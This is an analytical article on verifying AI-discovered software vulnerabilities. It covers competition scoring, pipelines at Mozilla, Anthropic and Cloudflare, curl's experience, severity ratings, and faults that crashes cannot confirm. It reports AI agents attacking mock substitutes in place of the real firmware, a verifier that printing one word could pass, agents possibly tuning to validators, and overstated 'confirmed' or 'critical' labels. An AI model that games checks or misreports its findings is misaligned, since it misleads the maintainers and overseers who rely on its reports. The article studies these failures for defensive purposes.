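The rules influenced what the teams' systems submitted. All seven systems submitted each distinct PoC immediately, because they lost points for delay but not for duplicates. Surplus patches counted as inaccurate, so four systems calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover all their PoCs. Three systems could write patches without a PoC, and all three delayed submitting them. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and also considered how well its patches with PoCs had done.

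In a separate task, the systems had to judge 13 written reports of possible vulnerabilities, eight true and five false, that came without PoCs. Three systems mainly checked whether a report matched a PoC they already had. This let them confirm reports but not refute them, because the lack of a matching PoC doesn't prove a report false. Buttercup answered only one report, correctly. Atlantis answered eight, but it wrongly matched its PoCs to two false reports, mistaking which claim those PoCs proved. Two systems that relied on a model's judgement could answer all 13 reports, and got nine and ten right.

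### Mozilla's hard gate

Mozilla had previously looked for vulnerabilities in Firefox by having GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the results as promising but too full of false positives for large-scale use. In 2026, Mozilla's engineers built a pipeline in which agents write and run test cases. They credit the better results to both this pipeline and more capable models.

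The pipeline starts many temporary virtual machines and assigns each one a file to search for bugs. The prompt says, in effect, that this part of the code contains a bug and instructs the agent to find it and build a test case. On its own, this prompt would encourage false reports, because the bug may not exist. Requiring the agent to produce a test case that reproduces the fault limits that risk.

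For memory errors, success means crashing a Firefox build compiled with sanitizers. The blog post *How Mozilla Crushed False Positives While Finding 271 Firefox Bugs with Mythos* (2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying, "If you make it crash, you win." The post also mentions a second model used as a judge.

Mozilla does let the agent change Firefox's source code, but only when the agent is looking for a way out of the sandbox. Firefox displays web pages in a sandboxed process, which has few permissions, and leaves sensitive operations to a privileged parent process. An agent looking for an escape assumes that an attacker has already taken over the sandboxed process and can run any code there. It may therefore modify Firefox, provided the modified code runs only in that process. For `read_name`, the equivalent would be letting the agent write its own program to send messages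 while forbidding it to change the server. The rule follows from what the attacker could control, so a verifier has to know what that includes.

Some test cases still require judgement about whether the situation they simulate could occur. One agent imitated a malicious DNS server by intercepting the functions Firefox uses to translate website names into network addresses. The resulting memory error matters only if a real server could send the same replies. Another published finding, that a compromised sandboxed process could send the parent process an image to decode, does not fit the crash criterion. This would be dangerous only in combination with a separate flaw in the decoder, so a crash could hardly have been the main evidence for the finding.

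Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The pipeline found many bugs that developers considered worth fixing, but readers can't calculate its false-positive rate because Mozilla does not say how many findings its engineers rejected.

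The engineers still had to remove duplicates, triage the remaining bugs, write and review patches, test the fixes and manage the releases. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla saves some of this effort by generally not building exploits to find out whether a bug could be used in a real attack. If ASan reports a symptom such as a use-after-free, Mozilla assumes an attacker could exploit the bug with enough work.

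### How Anthropic and Cloudflare divide the work

Anthropic's agents work in a container with no internet connection that holds the project and its source code. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate agents then take one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each agent finishes with either a report and PoC or a statement that it found no bug, which gives it an alternative to inventing a finding.

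The model does a final review of each report, and human experts then check the findings before Anthropic sends them to maintainers. The model so has a larger role in the verdict than in AIxCC, although ASan still supplies the evidence for memory errors.

Cloudflare requires more from the agent. Before filing a finding, the agent must state who the attacker is and which security boundary the attack crosses. This is meant to eliminate empty claims, such as the claim that someone with permission to write to a database can write to it. The agent must also supply a proposed patch and a PoC that runs on the original source code. An ordinary program checks that the cited files exist and that the patch and the PoC are valid code. A separate agent, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding.

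| | Mozilla | Anthropic | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent must supply | A test case that reproduces the fault | A PoC and steps to reproduce it, or a statement that it found no bug | The attacker and boundary, a PoC and a patch |
| Changes to the source code | Allowed in the sandboxed process when testing an escape | The agent may add debugging code while it searches | None when the PoC runs |
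| Main automated check | A crash in a sanitizer build, for memory errors | Another run of the same model | An ordinary program, then a separate agent |

Surviving findings go to a second Cloudflare system that runs on a different model. It removes duplicates and checks whether an attacker could reach each flaw in Cloudflare's real services. It also runs a differential test with the proposed patch, and a person must review the change before anyone merges it.

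By June 2026, Cloudflare's agents had produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another scaffold brought the total in the second system to 13,841. That system removed 5,442 duplicates and another 1,154 findings that were low-risk or belonged to a different repository, leaving 7,245 for engineers to act on. Checking every pair of findings for duplicates would take about 96 million comparisons, so an ordinary program first selects likely matches, and a model then decides whether a single fix would resolve them.

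Cloudflare writes that it treats a finding without a working proof of concept (PoC) as fake. But its figures include a "needs repro" category for plausible findings that a person must reproduce before anyone trusts them, so in practice the test is not strictly pass or fail.

The share of candidates that Cloudflare's validation rejected fell from 40% to 11%, which the company attributes to giving its agents better information about the code. But the agents could also have become better at satisfying the validator. Cloudflare does not report what share of the 7,245 findings engineers confirmed, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

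### How feedback changes the search

Once an agent can see test results, it also uses the test in its search for vulnerabilities. Cloudflare reports that the biggest improvement in quality came from giving its agents a sandbox where they could make programs crash. It had also connected Semgrep, which searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it, but the agents never used the tool in a month of runs. They read and ran the code instead.

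A failed test can influence later searches too. One Cloudflare agent reads the validation failures and rewrites the instructions for queued tasks. Agents can also record what they were missing, which they have done 25,472 times. One agent, for example, needed a virtual machine running FreeBSD to confirm a PoC. When a person provides the missing resource, the system repeats the task so that it can try again to test the finding.

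In AIxCC, several systems passed failed PoCs to a fuzzer, which could alter an input that nearly worked until it caused a crash. Mozilla's engineers found in their logs many failed attempts to escape the sandbox by a method that outside researchers had previously used with success. The attempts failed because Mozilla had since changed Firefox's design to block that method.

The choice of test also influences which vulnerabilities people look for. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are particularly easy to verify. A high confirmation rate from such a search is therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would do on other kinds of flaw.

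Feedback can also weaken a gate by giving an agent many chances to pass it. If a false claim has a one in 1,000 chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The chance may be higher if the agent learns from each rejection. Cloudflare automatically repeats searches that end without a finding, since an empty result may mean that a tool crashed. This is sensible, but it also gives agents more attempts on code that may have nothing wrong with it.

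AIxCC systems could ask during the round whether a submission had passed verification. According to DARPA, the accuracy multiplier was meant partly to discourage teams from using these checks for trial and error. The organizers also scored patches only after the deadline, using other teams' PoCs, so a system could not tune its patch to them. A reporting gate can also keep some of its tests hidden. The agent can run its PoC as often as it likes on its own copy of the program, while the verifier uses a clean build and limits how many times the agent may submit the same claim.

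## Is a confirmed fault always a security vulnerability?

A PoC that passes a verifier shows that the published program misbehaves on a particular input. Maintainers also need to know whether an attacker could supply that input, whether the project ever promised to withstand it, and how much harm it could cause. A report can correctly identify the fault and still be wrong about all three, but people often treat a single crash as evidence for all of them.

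### Five claims behind one crash

The table separates the claims about the 41-byte message that crashes the unpatched `read_name`. A threat model is a project's statement of which attackers and misuse it defends against.

| Claim | What it means for `read_name` | How it could be false despite a crash |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is real | The published program writes past the end of `name` | A mistake in the test harness caused the crash |
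| An attacker can reach it | A stranger can send the message to a running server | The server reads names only from a file that its administrator writes |
| It breaks the threat model | The project promises to withstand messages from strangers | The documentation tells users to accept messages only from trusted machines |
| An attacker can exploit it | The 24 extra bytes let the sender run commands, for example | A compiler protection stops the program before the bytes have any further effect |
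| It is severe | Taking over the server gives access to valuable data | The server has few permissions and holds nothing worth stealing |

A sanitizer report shows that the fault is real, provided the tester has rebuilt the original source and ruled out the harness as the cause. If the PoC arrives through the network port an outsider would use, the run is also good evidence that an attacker can reach the fault, at least in the tester's chosen configuration. A differential test also shows that the fault depends on the code the patch changed. The patch suggests that the developers thought the old behaviour was wrong, but developers patch ordinary bugs too, as Mozilla did with most of the Firefox bugs in Anthropic's first reports. Neither test establishes the threat model or the severity.

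Sometimes a crash is harmful in itself. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets a remote attacker crash any machine that answers over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. A PoC for that bug proves that a denial-of-service attack, which is one form of exploitation, is possible, but it doesn't show whether the attacker could do anything worse.

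The error type in a sanitizer report can also mislead. In November 2024, the fuzzer Syzkaller found a flaw in the Linux kernel and classified it as an out-of-bounds read, because KASAN reports the first forbidden access. Carlini and colleagues explain that the kernel then wrote to the same wrong location, so an attacker could change kernel memory as well as read it. Ranking findings by the sanitizer's label would have placed this one too low.

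### What "confirmed" meant in the Mythos scan of curl

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first report curl received from Anthropic's Mythos model. Stenberg never received the access that Anthropic had offered open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, so someone who had access ran the scan for him and sent the results on 6 May 2026. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and its report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

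After several hours of work, the curl security team agreed that one of the five was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. They judged another to be an ordinary bug. The other three described shortcomings that curl's API documentation already mentions, and the team classed them as false positives.

According to the report's note on methodology, several copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then inspected the source code again before recording a finding. The note doesn't mention running curl, so "confirmed" meant that the model had read the code a second time. The one-in-five result therefore doesn't show how well findings with a working PoC hold up.

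Running curl would probably not have removed the three false positives, however, because a PoC can also demonstrate documented behaviour. The fault is then real in the sense that the program does what the finding describes, but the project has warned its users to expect it. ASan wouldn't have helped either, because none of the five findings was a memory error. A reviewer has to compare the finding with the documentation, which a model can also do if its instructions require it.

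The same report listed about twenty bugs that the model did not consider vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model seems to have been better at noticing wrong behaviour than at deciding which behaviour mattered for security, though five findings are a small sample. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos scan found 18 more vulnerabilities, four of medium and 14 of low severity, which a later curl release fixed.

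Anthropic's November scan of curl, which came with reproducers, allows a rough comparison with the May sample. The share of claims that described a real problem rose from two in five to about nine in ten, but the share that the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities fell from one in five to one in nine. The May sample is tiny and curl had raised its bar in between, but the pattern is what one would expect if a PoC can establish that a fault is real but not that it is a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the November reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

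The fix proposed in one of the November claims would have replaced curl's correct code with code containing the vulnerability described in the claim. A reproducer can't prevent such a mistake, because it shows how the program behaves but not whether that behavior is correct.

### What Anthropic counts as valid

On its dashboard of 2 November 2026, Anthropic gives these totals for all its models:

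| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Six firms reproduce each finding they receive, decide whether the bug is real and rate its severity. They reviewed 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, with a warning on the dashboard that these may contain false positives.

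"Valid" means roughly that the fault is real, because Anthropic also counts duplicates and "won't fix" findings as valid. The dashboard's examples of "won't fix" are bugs outside the project's threat model and bugs in code that isn't typically reachable. A finding can therefore count toward the 94.2% even if it is wrong about whether the code is reachable and whether the bug falls within the threat model. Anthropic's reason is that the firms can say whether a bug is real, but only the maintainers can say whether they will fix it, and they answer much later.

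Anthropic also concedes that a firm may misjudge a finding, and it considers the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure. So far, 12% of the reported findings have led to a patch. This is a lower bound, since many maintainers have had little time to respond, and a finding may be unpatched only because nobody has got round to it.

The firms have not reviewed 31,590 candidates. The dashboard's figures alone would allow an overall validity rate from 16%, if none of those candidates were valid, to 99%, if all of them were. The real rate is unlikely to be near 16%, but the reviewed sample can't give a precise figure because Anthropic sends the severe findings first. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, made the same criticism of the May figures. At that time the firms had judged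 1,726 of 1,900 findings valid, or 90.8%.

The difference between the May and November totals shows that the firms reviewed another 4,476 findings and judged 4,283 of them (95.7%) valid, a higher rate than before May. The rate should have fallen if the firms had started with the most convincing candidates and then moved on to weaker ones. But newer models may have produced better candidates since May, and the firms may still be reviewing mainly the severe ones, so the rise is weak evidence about the tens of thousands that remain.

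### Agreement on severity

Anthropic's models rate the severity of each finding before any person sees it. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors matched Claude's rating exactly in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98%. Agreement was similar in a larger sample of 1,868 findings on Anthropic's November dashboard, where the firms that reviewed them matched Claude's rating exactly in 88.0% of cases and were within one level in 97.9%.

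| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

Agreement was weaker for the most urgent findings than overall. The firms kept only 170 of the 302 "critical" ratings, which mark the findings a maintainer would drop other work to read. The figure for agreement within one level is also less impressive than it looks, because the firms rated about two thirds of the findings high. A program that always answered "high" would be within one level in 97.1% of cases. But it would agree exactly in only 65%, so Claude's ratings do contain information.

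Mythos's severity ratings were much less accurate in Echo's study of the May findings. Help Net Security reports that 27 of the 88 published advisories had CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Mythos had rated eight of these critical, 15 high and four medium. Independent scoring and the maintainers' own assessments rated one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. Mythos's rating differed for 14 of the 27, with 13 overstated and one understated.

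Chance alone does not explain the gap. Agreement in 13 of 27 cases is compatible with a true rate of roughly 31% to 66%, well short of 89%. Echo's sample had a larger share of "critical" ratings, which Claude tends to get wrong, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Applying the firms' agreement rates from the table to Echo's mix of ratings would still give about 83% agreement.

The remaining difference probably comes from who judged the findings and which findings they judged. Anthropic's figures compare Claude with firms that Anthropic hired to review findings before disclosure, while Echo compared Claude with people who, in many cases, maintain the software. Echo's 27 findings had also already been published, and bugs that maintainers fix and publish early may not resemble the rest. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity found only 27 fixed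 findings listed when Anthropic was citing 88 advisories, so these may be the same 27.

Two of the downgrades show that the maintainers knew what each attack required and how much it could do. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs long jobs for separate groups of users, as critical because an attacker could control another group's jobs. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only jobs whose names the attacker knew. Mythos rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. That attack requires a token for the root account of the whole cluster, and it lets the attacker read data but not change it. In both cases, a PoC would succeed on a test machine if the tester had set up the credential beforehand.

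Anthropic says maintainers often apply their own rules that Claude can't see when it rates a finding. When a maintainer disagrees with Claude's rating, Anthropic's disclosure policy is generally to defer to the maintainer, with exceptions such as credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

All these comparisons leave out disagreement about whether a finding is a vulnerability at all, which was the most common kind at curl. Anthropic had rated one of the 45 November findings medium and 44 low, and the curl team changed 40 of the 45 ratings to "none". A four-level severity scale has no level for findings that aren't vulnerabilities, so the agreement rate on severity can be high even when such disagreements are frequent.

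### What an attempted exploit can add

Most of Claude's errors in Echo's sample were overstatements, but judgements based on source code can also understate a flaw. Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to write exploits for the flaws it found in the operating system FreeBSD, so that they could report the most severe flaws first. One 17-year-old flaw was in the NFS server, which shares files over a network. Like `read_name`, the server copied data from an outsider into an array without properly checking that the data would fit.

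The model's exploit gave complete control of the server to anyone who could reach it over the network, without an account. Someone reading the source might reasonably have expected only a crash, because compilers can protect a function with a stack canary, a secret value placed beside its arrays (unrelated to the canaries that testers plant on web servers). An overflow changes the value, and the program stops when it detects the change. FreeBSD's compiler settings added this protection only to certain functions, and the vulnerable one was not among them.

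The case is an illustration rather than a measured correction, because Carlini and colleagues write only that they might have thought the flaw unexploitable, not that they had to raise a lower rating. A careful reviewer could also have noticed the missing protection by inspecting the compiled function. But an exploit attempt depends on how the build really behaves, so it reveals wrong assumptions about the build's defences.

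A successful exploit shows that a fault is exploitable in the configuration tested, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence because the result depends on who tried. Help Net Security describes a benchmark in which Anthropic gave its models 50 known vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit in two of 250 trials, and Mythos Preview did so in 181 (72%). A reviewer who had relied on Opus 4.6 would have concluded that these flaws were almost never exploitable. The benchmark leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other protections, and no one outside Anthropic has replicated it, so 72% is not the rate at which Mythos Preview could attack ordinary Firefox users. The two models' results can still be compared because both were tested under the same conditions.

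### Should a memory error need an exploit before it gets a fix?

Many developers would object that proving exploitability is unnecessary for memory errors. If an attacker can reach an out-of-bounds write, developers should fix it, whether or not anyone has shown that it leads to something worse. Mozilla, for example, treats a use-after-free as exploitable without building the exploit.

The evidence on failed exploits supports the objection. Next year's agents may be able to exploit a flaw that today's can't. Attackers can also combine flaws. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview used two, three or four Linux vulnerabilities together to gain full control of a machine, when any one of them typically allowed only a single forbidden action, such as reading some kernel memory. A project that waited for proof that each flaw was exploitable by itself could leave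 every flaw used in such an attack unfixed. Writing an exploit can also take far more work than fixing the flaw, since adding a missing length check may take only one line.

The last of these arguments has become weaker, because requiring an exploit no longer means weeks of expert work. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic turned a known use-after-free bug in Linux into a working exploit in under a day, for less than $2,000 of model use. That is one favourable example, and the cost still adds up over thousands of findings.

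The objection also doesn't help maintainers decide what to fix first, and they cannot fix everything at once. They have acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's reports and patched 629. In a July survey by Echo of more than 80 American security leaders, 37% said the main obstacle to a safer supply chain was finding more vulnerabilities than they could repair. Echo sells products for that problem, but the dashboard also suggests that repairs lag behind discoveries. Many findings are still waiting to reach maintainers. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, calculated in September that 9.8% of Anthropic's findings had reached them, and the November totals put the share at about 13%.

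The objection is therefore a convincing argument against requiring an exploit before accepting or fixing a memory error. An exploit is more useful for setting priorities, since it can move a finding up the list, as in FreeBSD. A failed attempt to write an exploit is a poor reason to take a finding off the list.

A confirmed fault is a security vulnerability only if an attacker can reach it and the project has undertaken to defend against that attacker. If a fault occurs because a program ignored a library's documented rules, the library may not need a fix. Developers sometimes add a check anyway, because it takes little work and users make mistakes, but they can rightly call it an ordinary improvement rather than a security fix.

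### How often attackers use vulnerabilities found with AI

Another kind of evidence is whether attackers exploit the vulnerabilities. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) combined his own record of vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, for a total of 1,061 published vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI. Of these, 14 (1.3%) appeared in VulnCheck's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, including one of the 126 from Anthropic's project.

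The rate for all vulnerabilities, whatever their origin, was about the same. In the first half of 2026, the catalogue gained 1.4 entries for every 100 newly published vulnerabilities. With only 14 cases, the true rate for the AI-assisted group could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The data show no sign that attackers favour or avoid these vulnerabilities, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

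The 1.3% counts only vulnerabilities in the catalogue, which means that somebody exploited them, somebody else noticed and the evidence became public. It doesn't measure how many of the findings are real or how many an attacker could exploit. Attackers also consider more than how exploitable a flaw is when they choose targets. A third of the catalogue's new entries concerned content management systems, which run large numbers of public websites. An equally exploitable flaw in a rarely used library may never be exploited.

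The figure will probably rise with time. Vulnerabilities that entered the catalogue in the first half of 2026 did so a median of 80 days after publication, and Garrity notes that evidence of exploitation can surface months or years later. Many of the 1,061 were only a few months old when he counted them. The count also excludes vulnerabilities not yet published, which are most of those Anthropic's models have found.

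A low rate can be a sign of success if defenders found the flaws first and users installed the patches. Garrity considers the danger of AI-assisted discovery overhyped relative to the evidence so far. That is a fair description of the attacks seen up to June, but the unpatched findings could still be harmful if attackers had them.

The one exploited vulnerability from Anthropic's project was in Ghost, a system for publishing websites. It let a visitor without an account insert commands into the site's database and read anything stored there. Anthropic's dashboard lists it as critical. Such an attack doesn't need to access forbidden memory, so a sanitizer that looks for memory errors would not have detected it.

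## Which vulnerabilities cannot be confirmed this way?

A vulnerability can be very hard to find and still be easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues explain a good example, a 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that lets a remote attacker crash a machine. Two computers using TCP number the bytes they send. With an option called selective acknowledgement (SACK), the receiver can report that it has, say, bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of the holes, here a single entry for bytes 11 to 14. When a new report arrives, OpenBSD deletes any hole the report fills. If the report reveals a new gap beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, it adds a hole to the end of the list.

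If one report caused both steps, OpenBSD would delete the only entry and then try to attach the new one to it, so the kernel would write to an invalid address and crash. For this to happen, OpenBSD would have to judge that the reported range starts at or before byte 11 and also after byte 20. Byte numbers wrap round to zero after 2³², so OpenBSD uses the sign of the difference between two numbers to decide which comes first. That works only for numbers less than 2³¹ apart. OpenBSD never checked where the reported range started, so a range starting about 2³¹ bytes away could meet both conditions.

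A scaled-down version with numbers from 0 to 255 shows the error. Differences there wrap into the range from −128 to 127, and *a* comes before *b* if *a* − *b* is negative. For a range that starts at 143:

143 − 11 = 132, which wraps to −124
20 − 143 = −123

The number 143 therefore comes both before 11 and after 20. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and this was the most critical flaw it found. Confirming it takes only a test machine, which either crashes when the packets arrive or keeps running. Willison traced the fix to an OpenBSD notice of 25 March 2026, which calls it a reliability fix. People may disagree about that label even after seeing the machine crash.

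Other vulnerabilities are hard to confirm this way because they cause no observable crash, the fault appears only occasionally, or the tester cannot run the real software.

### When nothing forbidden happens

Suppose the message to `read_name` also specified an account, and the server changed that account's name without checking whether the sender owned it. Anyone could then rename anyone else. ASan would report nothing, because every read and write would stay inside its array. The bug would violate a rule about who may change what, and that rule may not be written anywhere in the program.

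Carlini and colleagues write that they "lose the ability to (near-)perfectly validate" Mythos Preview's reports of logic bugs, in which code does something its specification or security model doesn't allow. The logic bugs it found included ways to log in without a password and ways for visitors without an account to make themselves administrators. It also found that the Linux kernel deliberately gives ordinary programs a memory address that a defence against attacks relies on keeping secret. That code runs without error, so whether it is a flaw depends on what the kernel was supposed to hide.

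A tester can confirm a logic bug once somebody has stated the rule it breaks. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian et al., 2026) describes a system of agents that reproduces published vulnerabilities, including a missing permission check in Lunary, an AI development platform that also appears in BountyBench. The system's verifier puts a dataset with a known identifier into Lunary's database, sends a deletion request without logging in, and checks whether the dataset is gone. The result is as clear as a crash, but the deletion counts as an attack only because users who haven't logged in are not supposed to delete datasets.

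Published vulnerabilities are easier in this respect because the public record usually identifies the rule the software broke. CVE-Genie reproduced every authentication bypass that came with a public PoC and 36% of those without one. It reproduced 30% of use-after-free errors, but there were only ten, and none had a public PoC. So authentication flaws were not obviously harder to reproduce than memory errors when the agent knew the rule. An agent reporting a new flaw has to supply the rule itself and may get it wrong, as Mythos did when it reported behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

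Cryptographic code can also fail without any visible sign. Mythos Preview found weaknesses in popular encryption libraries that would let attackers forge certificates or decrypt other people's messages. A program that accepts a forged certificate continues to run as it would with a genuine one. The tester therefore has to take the oracle from the specification, which defines what a program must reject, and test with a certificate that violates one of those requirements.

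Some cryptographic mistakes don't show up in any single message. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, requires a different number for each message encrypted under the same key. If a program reuses a number, each message still decrypts correctly, so a tester has to compare two messages to see the mistake. A tester who doesn't know about the requirement wouldn't think to compare them.

### Supplying the missing rule

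Developers can write the missing rules as invariants, but they need one for each thing the software protects. Models could draft some of these, since Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. A person could then review a one-sentence rule instead of a long vulnerability report, and reuse the rule for later findings. Without that review, the model's claim would be checked only against a rule the model wrote itself.

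CVE-Genie shows why the review matters. The Python library sqlparse fails with a recursion error on deeply nested text. CVE-Genie's first verifier for this flaw accepted any failed run whose output contained the word "RecursionError", so a script could pass by printing that word. After a second model flagged this, the revised verifier checked the library's version and required the error to come from the right file in sqlparse. In a test on 15 vulnerabilities, removing the models that flag such problems reduced successful reproductions from 15 to eight.

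A published specification is a better source of rules than a model's guess, but it may be ambiguous or not cover the case. Turning each requirement into a test also takes work, and a passed test covers only the inputs tried.

A completed formal proof can cover all inputs, so it can show that a particular flaw is absent, which testing usually can't. A prover tries to show that a precisely stated property of a program always holds. For `read_name`, the property could be that `n` never exceeds 16 when the copy begins. Given the unpatched version, the prover might return `n` = 17 as a counterexample, which a tester could turn into a PoC. But people have to write the property and often guide the prover, which can take years of expert work for a large program. The proof also doesn't cover anything that its model of the program leaves out, such as how long each step takes.

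### Faults that appear only in some runs

A race condition is a bug that depends on the order in which simultaneous activities reach shared data. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes one in the Linux kernel's bonding code, which makes several network connections act as one. In broadcast mode, the kernel sends each packet through every connection. To save work, it copies the packet for every connection except the last, which gets the original. The kernel loops through a list of connections saved at the start, but checks the current list to decide which connection is last. If the current list changes in the meantime, the kernel can hand over the original twice and free the same memory twice.

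The race needs very precise timing, and a fuzzer gets no feedback that it is close until the race occurs. Model-assisted fuzzing eventually produced a crash report but no reliable way to reproduce the crash, and the stack trace alone did not reveal the cause. An agent worked out from the report that a race could explain the crash, then wrote a PoC to check.

Let *q* be the probability that one run of the unpatched build shows the fault. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

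1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a fault appears in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 150 runs is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. A tester who then runs the patched build 150 times would therefore see no failures about 5% of the time, even if the patch did nothing.

The differential rule, which requires a fault in the unpatched build and none in the patched one, assumes that a build always responds to a PoC the same way. If the fault is intermittent, the result depends partly on chance. The table shows how often the test would accept a PoC with a 2% fault rate if the tester ran each build the same number of times and counted a build as failing if it faulted even once.

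| Runs of each build | Accepted if the patch works | Accepted if the patch does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 23% |
| 150 | 95% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

When a fault appears only rarely, a test that runs the unpatched and patched builds once each accepts a useless patch about as often as a perfect one, so passing is almost no evidence that the patch works. Rarer faults need more runs. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs to give a 95% chance of seeing it.

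In practice, the tester doesn't know *q*. Suppose 150 runs of the unpatched build produce three faults, and 150 runs of the patched build produce none. If the patch did nothing, each fault was equally likely to occur in either batch. The chance that all three occurred in the unpatched batch is about one in eight, so the result is weak evidence that the patch worked. With five faults against none, the chance falls to about 3%. At a 2% fault rate, a tester should expect to need around 250 runs of each build to see five faults in the unpatched one.

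A patch can also make a race rarer without removing it, because an extra check changes the timing. If the rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, there would be an 86% chance that 150 runs of the patched build were all clean. More runs would help, but the tester should also check that the patch prevents the harmful order of events.

### Controlling the order of events

A controlled scheduler decides which thread runs at each step. Once a tester knows the order that triggers the fault, the scheduler can impose it every time and impose the corresponding order on the patched build, which makes an ordinary differential test possible again. Finding the order takes the most work, since two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A scheduler can start with orders that involve few switches between threads, because many races need only one or two. The tester must also check that the unmodified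 program could follow the same order, and an attacker would still have to produce it without the scheduler.

Record-and-replay tools save whatever varies between runs, such as thread order and external input, so a developer can repeat a recorded crash exactly while looking for the cause. Recording slows the program, and some tools run only one thread at a time, which can prevent certain races from occurring. A tester also generally can't replay the recording on a patched build as a control, because the patched build executes different instructions.

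A less demanding measure is to start every run from the same state. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes K-REPRO, an agent that reproduces known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. It starts its virtual machine from a saved snapshot, so memory begins with the same contents each time. Races were still much harder to reproduce than other flaws. In a single run on each vulnerability, K-REPRO reproduced seven of 24 races (29.2%) and 49 of 76 other flaws (64.5%).

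### When the tester cannot run the real target

Vulnerabilities can be hard to confirm in software that needs particular hardware. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the CVE numbers of 30 vulnerabilities in routers, cameras and similar devices. The agents had to find the right firmware (the software built into the device), unpack it, run the vulnerable program without the device and trigger the flaw. Five models each made three attempts at every vulnerability. Agents triggered the flaw in the real program for only eight of the 150 combinations of model and vulnerability (5.3%).

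The hardest step was getting the program to run. Many of the devices use a different type of processor from the test machine, so the agent has to emulate that processor. The program may also fail to start without settings that the device keeps in its own memory. Six of the 16 successful runs involved a Xiaomi router with the same processor type as the test machine, so the agent didn't need to emulate one.

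In 45.3% of the runs, the agent built a substitute, such as a small server containing a similar flaw, and attacked that instead of the real firmware. These runs often produced valid crash signals and convincing reports even though the firmware never ran. For one Xiaomi vulnerability, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable and wrote mock servers. In the remaining run, it checked Xiaomi's download site and found the firmware.

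He et al. gave no credit for attacking a substitute. A reporting gate that requires the original firmware would also reject these findings, but somebody has to get that firmware running or buy the device. The 5.3% measures the whole task, including this setup, so it would be too pessimistic for a tester who already had a working setup. A language model did the scoring, but it had to cite a file or log entry for each point it awarded.

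Ordinary servers and desktop programs can cause similar problems. An application may need a database, a login service and several other programs, each in the right version and with the right settings. Seven of the vulnerabilities in CVE-Genie's main test could not run on its Linux machine because they needed Windows, macOS or a Microsoft web server. At Mozilla, the wrong settings instead made some false findings pass. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, engineer Brian Grinstead says the pipeline produced fewer than 15 false positives in total. Most arose because the agent had changed a precondition, for example by switching on a preference meant only for testing.

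Writing the setup in a form that a computer can rebuild helps with vulnerabilities that depend on configuration. *NICE* (2026) has agents write a recipe for the whole environment and a test of the vulnerability, at an average of $0.73 and about an hour per attempt. Other people can then rebuild the same environment, but the recipe still has to include the setting that makes the software vulnerable.

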